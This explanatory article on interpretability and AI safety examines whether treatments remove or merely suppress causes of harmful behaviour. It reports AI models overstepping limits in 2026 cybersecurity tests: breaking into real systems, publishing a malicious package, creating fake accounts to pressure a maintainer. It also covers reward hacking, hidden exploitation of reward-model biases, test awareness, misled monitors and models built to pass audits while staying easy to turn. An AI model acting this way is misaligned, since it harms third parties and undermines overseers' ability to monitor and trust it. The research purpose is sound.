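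The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that reduction came from the corrections and their effect on the rest of the answer. Without the probes running alongside it, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. The reward probes still worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, so training had not visibly destroyed the signal it relied on. Prasad and colleagues think that in this case learning to make good corrections was easier than learning to evade the probes, and they warn that more training could change that.

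So penalising or rewarding an internal signal doesn't always make the behaviour harder to detect. It seems safer when the model can't gain by altering the activations that the probe reads, when training keeps the model close to its starting point, and when the desired behaviour is easier to learn than a way around the signal. BLOCK-EM with longer training meets the last condition poorly, because the data still reward bad advice and the persona helps produce it. Developers who train on some features would also do well to keep others for monitoring, as Prasad and colleagues did with the probes that find false claims.

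### The bad examples are still there

If longer training on the same data brings misalignment back, the data are an obvious candidate for the cause that blocking doesn't address. Each pass adds pressure to fit the bad examples, and adopting the persona is one of the easier ways to fit them. Removing the examples would end that pressure, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept them because they wanted the model to learn bad advice in one field. In practice, a developer would be more likely to use blocking because they couldn't tell which examples were bad.

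Training on good examples can undo broad misalignment and some of the specific bad behaviour a model has learned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers on their tests, while 120 examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. After further training, the model trained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Good examples from the original field seem to have reversed more of the effects of the bad ones.

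How much emergent misalignment bad examples produce depends on the training method and on how close the examples are to a persona the model already has. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned if they trained only a small add-on to the weights, but only 0.3% were if they trained all the weights. They suggest that an add-on has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training draws on a persona the model already has. With harmful medical advice, both methods produced misalignment in more than 20% of answers.

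The persona may itself come from ordinary human writing. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to the features that control misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is consistent with the idea, but doesn't establish that a model trained without these stories would lack the features. Removing all such writing from the training data would also leave a model knowing much less about fiction and history.

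Blocking changes inside a model during fine-tuning can also weaken useful abilities. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions that several misaligned models shared. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, while a measure of the model's ability to portray a bad character on request fell by more than 60%. Novelists might need that ability, as might developers who want the model to recognise manipulation.

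The bad examples can add to the problem only during training. If a developer makes one pass through the data with the features blocked and then stops, the model's behaviour depends on what that pass left in the weights. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, the model learned to give bad advice, as the researchers intended. The pass may also leave the beginnings of another route to broad misalignment, which is too weak to affect the answers but which later training could strengthen.

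## Can looking inside a model reveal where harmful behaviour came from?

Blocking, steering and unlearning are all ways to treat harmful behaviour. Researchers can also use internal methods to find out what produced the behaviour, and then correct the training data, the reward or the setting in which the model works. An internal method used this way has to identify the cause correctly but doesn't have to remove it.

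A harmless fault in Claude Opus 4.6 shows how looking inside a model can help reveal where a behaviour came from. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated the fault in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In one prompt that mentioned vodka, the activations contained signs of a Russian-speaking user before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word was probably not the cause. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the fine-tuning data.

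The obvious remedy is to correct the examples, which doesn't require intervening inside the model. The matching examples are strong circumstantial evidence, but to show that they caused the fault, someone would have to train the model without them and see whether the switching stops.

### Reading activations in words

The tool in this case was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the model. One copy, $V$, receives an activation $h$ and describes it in a short text $z$. The other, $R$, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

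$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|_2^2,\qquad z\sim V(h).$$

If $R$ can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain much of the activation's information. The NLAs in the study recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula does not require the description to be true, and many descriptions contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text the model was reading, which they could check against the text. They had no such check for claims about what the model was "thinking".

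Even a true description doesn't show that the model uses the information, and neither does a good probe score, so the researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. This made it give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did.

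That is causal evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its answer, although the result was sensitive to small changes in the prompt. It doesn't explain why the model favours rewarded answers over requested ones, a preference that presumably comes from training.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can study the effect of training by comparing the model before and after it, as Wang and colleagues did to find the toxic persona feature. Steering can then show which internal differences affect the behaviour, but not which training examples produced those differences.

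If two models differ only in one part of their training, a difference in their behaviour is evidence that this part caused it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a comparison in an experiment on reward hacking. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments (tasks with automatic scoring) that were open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree.

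The experiment shows that rewarding a lot of cheating can cause serious misalignment, but not that cheating caused any particular failure in a released model, whose training contained a much smaller share of tasks that rewarded it. Anthropic compared behaviour, so the result reveals little about what changed inside the model.

### Finding a planted cause

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their tool on a model whose misalignment had a known cause. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

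AI agents then investigated the model. To succeed, they had to discover that it had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Some agents managed this using only an NLA and talking to the model, even though the NLA's training data did not include the documents about the study. SAEs did not reliably help. An NLA trained on a later layer often revealed individual biases but did not reveal the idea that connected them.

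Other agents could search the training data. They did better when given only the pre-training data, which contained the documents, than when given the data from every stage. When they had all the data, they tended to assume that misalignment comes from later training and searched mainly there.

In a real investigation, nobody knows the cause in advance. A search may find training documents that resemble the behaviour, but the resemblance could be a coincidence, or the documents could be one of many causes. Investigators can determine how much the documents contribute only by training the model with and without them.

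### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In August, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed.

In the tests, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target.

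The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5, this time after testers had deliberately enabled internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute found no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

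Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took them at their word. By the end of August, it attributed the incidents to a security failure and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models seemed to interpret evidence so they could keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

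Naming both kinds of failure makes sense on the interventionist account of causes. The models could not have reached real systems if someone had isolated the test environment properly, and the open connection would have done no harm if the models had stopped when the evidence showed they had left the exercise. Fixing only the environment would leave a model that might act the same way the next time a barrier fails.

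### What the investigators compared

Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, relied heavily on resampling. Investigators edited the record of an incident at a particular point, reran the model from there and checked whether it still took the harmful action. This meant they did not have to trust the model's account of its own motives.

They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but something in the context changed how it interpreted that evidence.

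The table shows some of the resampling results. The "research model" is an unreleased Anthropic model that broke into a third party's system and eventually stopped when it recognised a real company.

| Model | What the investigators added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet was real | No significant change in actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
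| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the action | Stopped 90% of the time, compared with 0% without it |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Research model | A sentence in its reasoning that the target was real | Stopped 100% of the time |
| Research model | A sentence in its reasoning that the internet was simulated | Stopped 0% of the time |
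| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | Acted against it about 67% of the time, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it about 23% of the time |

These results suggest that similar failures had different causes. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, but it assumed it had permission. Telling it that it did not have permission worked, while giving it more proof that the company was real did not.

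The internal evidence was weaker. NLA descriptions suggested that the environment was real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation. A second tool found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model wrote about a simulation than in comparable text (11.6% compared with 8.2%). Anthropic treats these findings as inconclusive on their own. An NLA also described some of the model's answers to investigators as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the NLA may only have been describing the text.

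The same tools detected no such unspoken doubts in the research model's reasoning during its incident, so they don't detect hidden doubts in every case. Still, the investigation's main conclusions would stand without the internal evidence, and looking inside the model contributed less than rerunning it with edited evidence.

### Does "motivated reasoning" name a cause?

In motivated reasoning, a person's wish to reach some conclusion distorts how they weigh the evidence. For the term to apply to a model, the model's pursuit of its task would have to distort its reading of the evidence, and that reading would have to influence what it does. If investigators use the term only because a model misread evidence and carried on, they have redescribed the behaviour without explaining it.

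There is good evidence that the research model's interpretation of its situation affected its actions, because changing one sentence about whether the target was real determined whether it stopped. The link is much weaker in Mythos 5. When that model was about to commit to the malicious package, hints that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the hints.

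AISI found much the same in simulated versions of its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. So the story about a simulation may often have accompanied the attacks without making them possible.

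The evidence that the task distorted how the model interpreted information is mostly indirect. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm less often after it had committed to its plan, but much other text had also accumulated by then, which could explain the change. Anthropic came closer to changing the motive when it told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty. The model then gave up every time, within four turns of losing its original target. This shows that pressure to finish affected the model's actions, but not that it distorted how the model interpreted information.

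A reminder lost more than half of its effect after three turns of the model's own activity, which suggests a simpler explanation for part of the behaviour. Mythos 5 may have tended to continue whatever it had just been doing, and that tendency could look like a motive. Anthropic's September assessment instead uses the term "biased reasoning", which fits the evidence better because it doesn't imply a motive.

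Researchers can sometimes show how biased reasoning arises. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used circuit tracing to study the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes how researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with a wrong hint. Claude wrote out convincing steps to the wrong answer, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint instead of doing the calculation. In that case, "motivated reasoning" would be shorthand for a mechanism that researchers had observed. For the cybersecurity incidents, the internal tools read activations at separate points and did not trace the steps that led to the behaviour.

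"Recklessness" also describes a tendency without explaining where it came from. The label is still useful because evaluators can use it to predict behaviour in new situations, then test those predictions. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Looking for the origin in training

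Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its models' training and found no single root cause. Mild forms occurred in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for five recent models. The rates did not rise during training, which is evidence against rewards steadily reinforcing the bias.

One pattern did resemble the incidents. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its environment was simulated. Most of these episodes involved computer tasks with faults that made the intended solution impossible. The model was right that the environments were simulated. It may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, but so far this is only a plausible explanation.

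The best evidence comes from a comparison of two models that started from the same point midway through Mythos 5's training. One continued training with a broader set of environments designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The other became the released Mythos 5. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe bias, their shared starting point averaged about 5.2. The model trained with the broader set fell to 2.8, and the released model fell to 4.1.

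Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers that a mistake. Their absence counts as a cause, just as a gardener's failure to water a plant can be a cause of its death. It explains why training didn't remove more of the bias, but not how the bias arose. The comparison also involved only one model of each kind, so some of the difference may be chance.

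### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators usually notice this only if the model says so in its output. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test, but an NLA described its activations with the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

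Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs across 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of responses in ten evaluations, and in seven of those it never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding conversations, and those cases were conversations about designing evaluations.

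Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure moved as expected. They built a steering direction from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. Steering towards awareness raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests gave equal or lower readings in all eleven evaluations.

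The measure is better for making comparisons than for estimating absolute levels. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, probably because 50 tokens can easily miss the relevant passage in a response thousands of tokens long.

The same steering can help to show whether good conduct depends on awareness. An evaluator keeps the prompt fixed, lowers the model's awareness internally and compares the rate of harmful behaviour with the rate under equally strong steering in a random direction:

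$$\Delta=P(\text{harm}\mid\text{awareness lowered})-P(\text{harm}\mid\text{random steering}).$$

If $\Delta$ is clearly positive, some of the good conduct probably depended on the model recognising the test. If $\Delta$ is near zero, the steering may have failed, so the evaluator also has to check that the measured awareness fell. A positive result can mislead too, because the direction may also carry something other than awareness, such as general caution. Even so, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives steering a model not to think it is being tested as an example of what internal methods add to other techniques.

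The cybersecurity incidents complicate this experiment. In the blackmail test, the worry is that the model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. But in Anthropic's simulated exercise, in every run where the model took severely harmful actions, it also reasoned that the environment, or at least the people in it, was not real. Believing that it is being judged is different from believing that nobody can get hurt, and steering the model along one direction might change both beliefs.

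According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training improved them or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If the improvement persisted after steering lowered that awareness, that would support the training explanation.

### Detecting cheating and removing the reward for it

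A probe can detect cheating without addressing its cause. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on which of three leading open models and three common tests of AI agents were used. Goodfire compared activations on simple, artificial examples of code and found a direction that accompanies this behaviour. Texts unrelated to those examples also activate it strongly, including one about computers designed to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. The direction therefore seems to represent gaming a measure in general.

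Goodfire's probes caught cases of cheating that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed, though this doesn't show that the signal the probes detect causes the cheating.

Suppose a model can get full marks on a programming task by copying the expected answers. A probe can flag the run, and the developer can stop it. But the task would still give full marks for copying, so training on it would continue to encourage cheating whenever the probe missed a case. To remove that incentive, the developer has to repair the task or its scoring. Goodfire suggests using the probes to find broken or impossible tasks so that developers can fix them before training continues. This avoids the risk of penalising the model for setting off the probe, which can teach it to cheat undetected.

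Anthropic made a more complete correction while training Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, researchers noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from a version of the model that had not yet learned the habit. Researchers didn't need to look inside the model to diagnose the problem, because the evidence was in its code comments and replies.

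Correctly detecting a problem doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed, either. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. But it later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have.

### When written reasoning reveals less

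Mythos 5's written reasoning misled a monitor as well as investigators. In the software repository incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Written reasoning may also contain less of what matters. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms. It now focuses more on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without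 writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving practical safety problems directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Current tools can't replace a model's written reasoning as a guide to where a problem lies. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so it is impractical to use on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Probes take little enough compute to run throughout, but each one detects only a property that somebody chose beforehand. Investigators therefore still need a clue about where to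 look or what to look for, and until now the model's own writing has often provided it.

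## What evidence would separate a removed cause from a suppressed symptom?

If a model behaves well after a developer treats a harmful behaviour, the treatment may have removed the cause or only suppressed the symptom. A useful test has to give different results in these two cases.

### Models built to pass an audit

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, deliberately built models that look safe in an ordinary audit but are easy to turn. They started from three small open chatbots and compared three versions of each. The base version is the chatbot as its developer released it, with its safety training. The harmful version has had further training on answers that comply with dangerous requests. The dissociated version refuses such requests, as the base does, but complies when someone adds a small, fixed vector to its activations at a middle layer.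 This "nudge" turns the activation $h$ into

$$h+0.06\,\rho\,\hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ is the direction from the base's average activation on harmful requests to the harmful version's, and $\rho$ is the average size of the base's activations at that layer.

The researchers made the dissociated version by training a copy of the base to comply when the nudge was present and refuse when it was absent. They also penalised changes to its ordinary output probabilities and trained its middle-layer activations to be closer to those of the harmful version.

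Audits that only observed the models found nothing wrong. The dissociated versions were at least as safe as their base models on direct harmful requests, and a probe trained to tell the base model's refusals from harmful answers gave the two versions nearly identical scores. Differences appeared when the researchers changed the models' activations or weights. In each cell below, the first figure is for the base model and the second is for the dissociated version.

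| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Compliance after an optimised change to the activations | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Compliance under steering along $\hat d$ | 0% / 96% | 8% / 83% | 17% / 88% |
| Compliance when the base continues from the version's activations | 0% / 17% | 2% / 55% | 13% / 43% |
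| Steps of harmful fine-tuning before 80% of answers comply | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

The optimised changes were no larger than the nudge, and the search for them did not use the nudge's direction. Random changes of the same size never produced more than 12% compliance. The dissociated versions also lost their resistance sooner when the dataset for the harmful fine-tuning had not been used to build them.

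Jiang and colleagues summarise such attacks in a latent vulnerability score, which divides the loss of safety by the size of the change that caused it:

$$\text{LVS}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;S(y)-S(y')\big)}{\log(1+\|\delta\|_2)+0.0001}.$$

Here $S$ rates how harmless an answer is, $y$ is the normal answer, and $y'$ is the answer after the change $\delta$. At the nudged layer, the median score was 2.5 to 3.1 times higher for the dissociated versions than for their bases. The harmful versions scored close to zero because their normal answers were already harmful, so a low score is reassuring only for a model that starts out safe.

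The study doesn't show that observation has to fail. On 15 jailbreak prompts, the dissociated Llama complied with 33% and its base with none. The researchers attribute the difference to the small sample, since the Gemma models differed slightly in the opposite direction. But when they optimised an adversarial string for each of 25 requests, the dissociated Llama complied with 52% and the base with 16%. A larger set of jailbreaks might have exposed this model without any access to its internals. The probe also read activations only from the answers. At the end of the prompt, the dissociated versions' middle-layer activations were 98% to 99% of the way from the base's to the harmful version's, measured along the direction between them. But an auditor would have needed a harmful version to find that direction.

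The base versions also contain the cause, since they became harmful within 25 steps. The tests therefore measured how close each model was to harmful behaviour, not whether the cause was absent. Jiang and colleagues present their models as proof that such a gap can exist, and they don't claim that normal training produces it. They also tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers complied with none of 60 requests under either optimised changes or steering. But the ordinary Llama-3-8B complied with only 2% and 8% respectively, so circuit breakers could have reduced compliance only slightly. Among the four safety-trained models, only Qwen2.5-7B complied clearly more often under steering in a chosen direction (16 of 60 requests) than in a random one (8 of 60).

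### Prompts that resemble the training data

The easiest test for misalignment is to check for the conditional kind that Dubiński and colleagues found, which appears when a prompt resembles the training examples. The tester writes a second version of each of a set of ordinary questions, adding cues by borrowing the subject, format or instructions of the suspected training examples. The tester then gives both versions to the treated model and to a model that never saw those examples. The cues should affect both models equally if the treatment removed the cause, but the treated model should misbehave more when the cues are present if the treatment only suppressed it.

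The untreated comparison matters because some cues ask for bad behaviour outright, so a misaligned answer proves little by itself.

Even with this control, a good result covers only the cues the testers tried. Relying on a single question can also mislead. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish, misaligned answers under the coding prompt sometimes became rarer as the share of insecure code in training rose, and this held across six training runs. A tester who used only that question could mistake the effect of more insecure code for that of a better safety method.

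For knowledge a model has been made to forget, the equivalent test is to ask for it in a different way. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that simply rephrasing the question, or putting five examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

### Relearning speed

In a relearning test like the one Lee and colleagues used, the tester takes some of the removed material and trains two models on it, the treated model and one that never learned the material. If the cause is gone, the two should learn at about the same speed. If the treated model learns much faster, it probably kept something that helps it relearn the material.

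An experiment on image classifiers shows that the test can distinguish removal from suppression. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took models whose backdoors appeared to be gone and retrained them on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. In models treated with two of the best defences, the backdoor's success rate returned to averages of about 82% and 85%. It stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor and in models that the researchers had trained on the real trigger images with the correct labels, which suggests that this training came much closer to removing the backdoor.

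The test can give a badly wrong answer without the never-learned model for comparison. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) describes networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with one digit left out of the training data. After the researchers refitted only the last layer on all the digits, these networks recognised the missing digit 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% for networks that had seen it from the start. The features learned from the other digits were apparently good enough to recognise it. Another measure, based on how well one linear map could turn a network's features into those of the original network, separated the two groups much better (58.6% and 97.1%).

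The results also depend on the relearning method. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), models that had never seen one of ten kinds of object typically reached about 66% accuracy on it with one relearning method and 12% with another. On a harder set of images, such models reached about 85% with both methods. The control therefore has to go through the same procedure as the treated model. Several controls are better than one, because networks trained on the same data vary from run to run.

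It is also hard to compare how much models improve with retraining when they start at different accuracies. If one rises from 25% to 60% and another from 40% to 62%, the first gains more but still scores lower. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by comparing models at points where their accuracy on the forgotten material is nearly the same before retraining.

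Developers can also train a model specifically to relearn slowly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes one such method. Slow relearning is a sensible goal for a safeguard, but training for it makes it weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the training may only have made the model harder to retrain.

### Recovery with the method in place

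Evaluators can also keep the treatment in place and look for the smallest change to the activations that brings the behaviour back. They should run the same search on a model that never had the behaviour. If the treatment only suppressed the behaviour, a much smaller change should work in the treated model. If it removed the cause, the two models should need changes of about the same size.

Cui and colleagues recovered biology answers from a model while a clamp was active. They compared these with the model's own earlier answers, but not with answers from a model that had never learned the biology. Their comparison is enough to show that the clamped features are not a complete bottleneck, but it doesn't show how much of the recovered behaviour the search created.

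Their experiment on refusals shows why the quality of the recovered answer matters: an answer without a refusal may just be the output of a damaged model. With the clamp on, a small change stopped the model from refusing 23 of 24 harmful requests, but only 15 of the new answers resembled what the model had written before the clamp. When they clamped 61 features instead, none of the 64 recovered answers opened with a refusal, but only 8 resembled the originals.

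Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* adds to Hewitt's evidence that a direction can control a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Among steering directions for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, those with the largest effects on behaviour were almost perpendicular to the SAE features for the concepts they were supposed to represent.

### Further training, and training again

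A treated model may also have to resist training that rewards the old behaviour. With BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer. But training on the same bad advice also makes an untreated model misaligned, so this failure doesn't show whether the first pass through the data with blocking left a hidden tendency behind. To find out, researchers would have to stop after that pass, remove BLOCK-EM's penalty, and train the blocked model and a fresh copy on the same new examples. If the blocked model became misaligned faster, the first pass had left something in its weights.

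The most direct test of a suspected cause is to train again without it. The developer starts from the same point, replaces the suspected examples with harmless ones, and keeps everything else the same. If the behaviour doesn't appear, those examples were a cause of it, and the new model is the standard a treated model should match. If the behaviour still appears, the examples may not be a cause, or another cause may have produced it in their absence. The secure-code models used to study emergent misalignment come close to this test, although they don't separate intent from code quality as the educational version does.

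Two runs can also differ by chance, so the developer should repeat each of them. The comparison with the retrained model should include questions that played no part in training or unlearning, as well as familiar prompts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared 820 attempts to unlearn invented facts against matched retrained models. It reports that a common measure of closeness to the retrained model's outputs can give better scores to models with leftover knowledge.

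### Did the test create the behaviour?

A critic can reply that enough retraining, or a large enough change to the activations, creates some of the behaviour these tests seem to uncover. The critic can also argue that general knowledge lets a model relearn quickly.

Min and colleagues trained a small network to make slight changes to images that would reactivate a backdoor. Their first version worked on treated models, but it also worked on clean models, which had no backdoor. Its success on a treated model therefore didn't show that a backdoor remained, and they had to add a penalty for misleading a model treated with the correct labels.

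Retraining can also supply information that helps a model answer questions it wasn't trained on. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 questions from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it can't have known the answers. Yet after the training it did significantly better on TOFU questions it had not seen, probably because the questions share patterns that make some answers easier to guess. Someone running a relearning test on TOFU could mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge.

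Prompts can carry information too. In an earlier study, an optimised string of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions with four options each. Feng and colleagues estimate the information needed to specify that many answers and the most that such a string could hold:

$$1300\times\log_2 4\times0.55\approx1430\text{ bits},\qquad 100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1500\text{ bits}.$$

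The string could in principle hold the answers, but the researchers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it is unclear how the answers to the other questions would have got in. The format of the test is a more serious worry, because with such a string the model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time but was right only 26.3% of the time when it had to write the answer itself.

Several experiments avoid the problem by retraining models on data that can't supply what they test for. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Doshi and Stickland restored performance almost completely by training on unrelated data, which is unlikely to have taught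 a model hazardous biology.

A model with a known hidden ability is also a useful control, because it shows whether a test can detect an ability that is there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) uses models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Training them on a weaker model's answers, without the password, made them better than that model. They can't have learned the extra ability from those answers, so the training must have unlocked an ability they already had.

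General knowledge can also make a model learn faster, and ruling that out takes a different control. A student who knows chemistry will learn about explosives faster than one who doesn't, even if neither has read about explosives before. The never-learned model must therefore be the same size as the treated model and have had the same training apart from the suspected material. Both models then know general chemistry, so that knowledge can't explain any remaining difference in how fast they learn.

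Retrained controls are least common for knowledge from pre-training, where they would be most useful. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, most studies avoid retraining from scratch because of the cost. Instead, they fine-tune a model on chosen material, use unlearning to remove it, and compare the result with other unlearning methods. Some, such as *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), do include a retrained control, because repeating only the fine-tuning takes little compute. But Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust for knowledge added by fine-tuning than for knowledge from pre-training. Studies with a retrained control therefore tend to test unlearning on an easier case.

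The cost of retraining also limits this comparison for image models. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones, but left out its largest dataset because training a generator on it from scratch would have cost too much. On pictures of faces, every unlearned model recovered the forgotten attribute more readily than the retrained model did, but results differed sharply between datasets.

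For knowledge from pre-training, language models with proper controls do exist. Lee and colleagues and Roland and colleagues trained models on filtered data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues released a matched set that includes a model trained on unfiltered data, models trained on filtered data, and a model trained on unfiltered data and then given circuit-breaker training. Other researchers can use the filtered models as controls without having to pre-train their own.

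### What one result is worth

No single test is decisive, so a developer has to judge how far each result should change their mind. Suppose that a developer thinks removal and suppression equally likely. A treated model then passes a relearning test that 80% of models with the cause removed would pass, but only 20% of models with the cause suppressed. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these figures:

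$$\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{suppressed}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=4.$$

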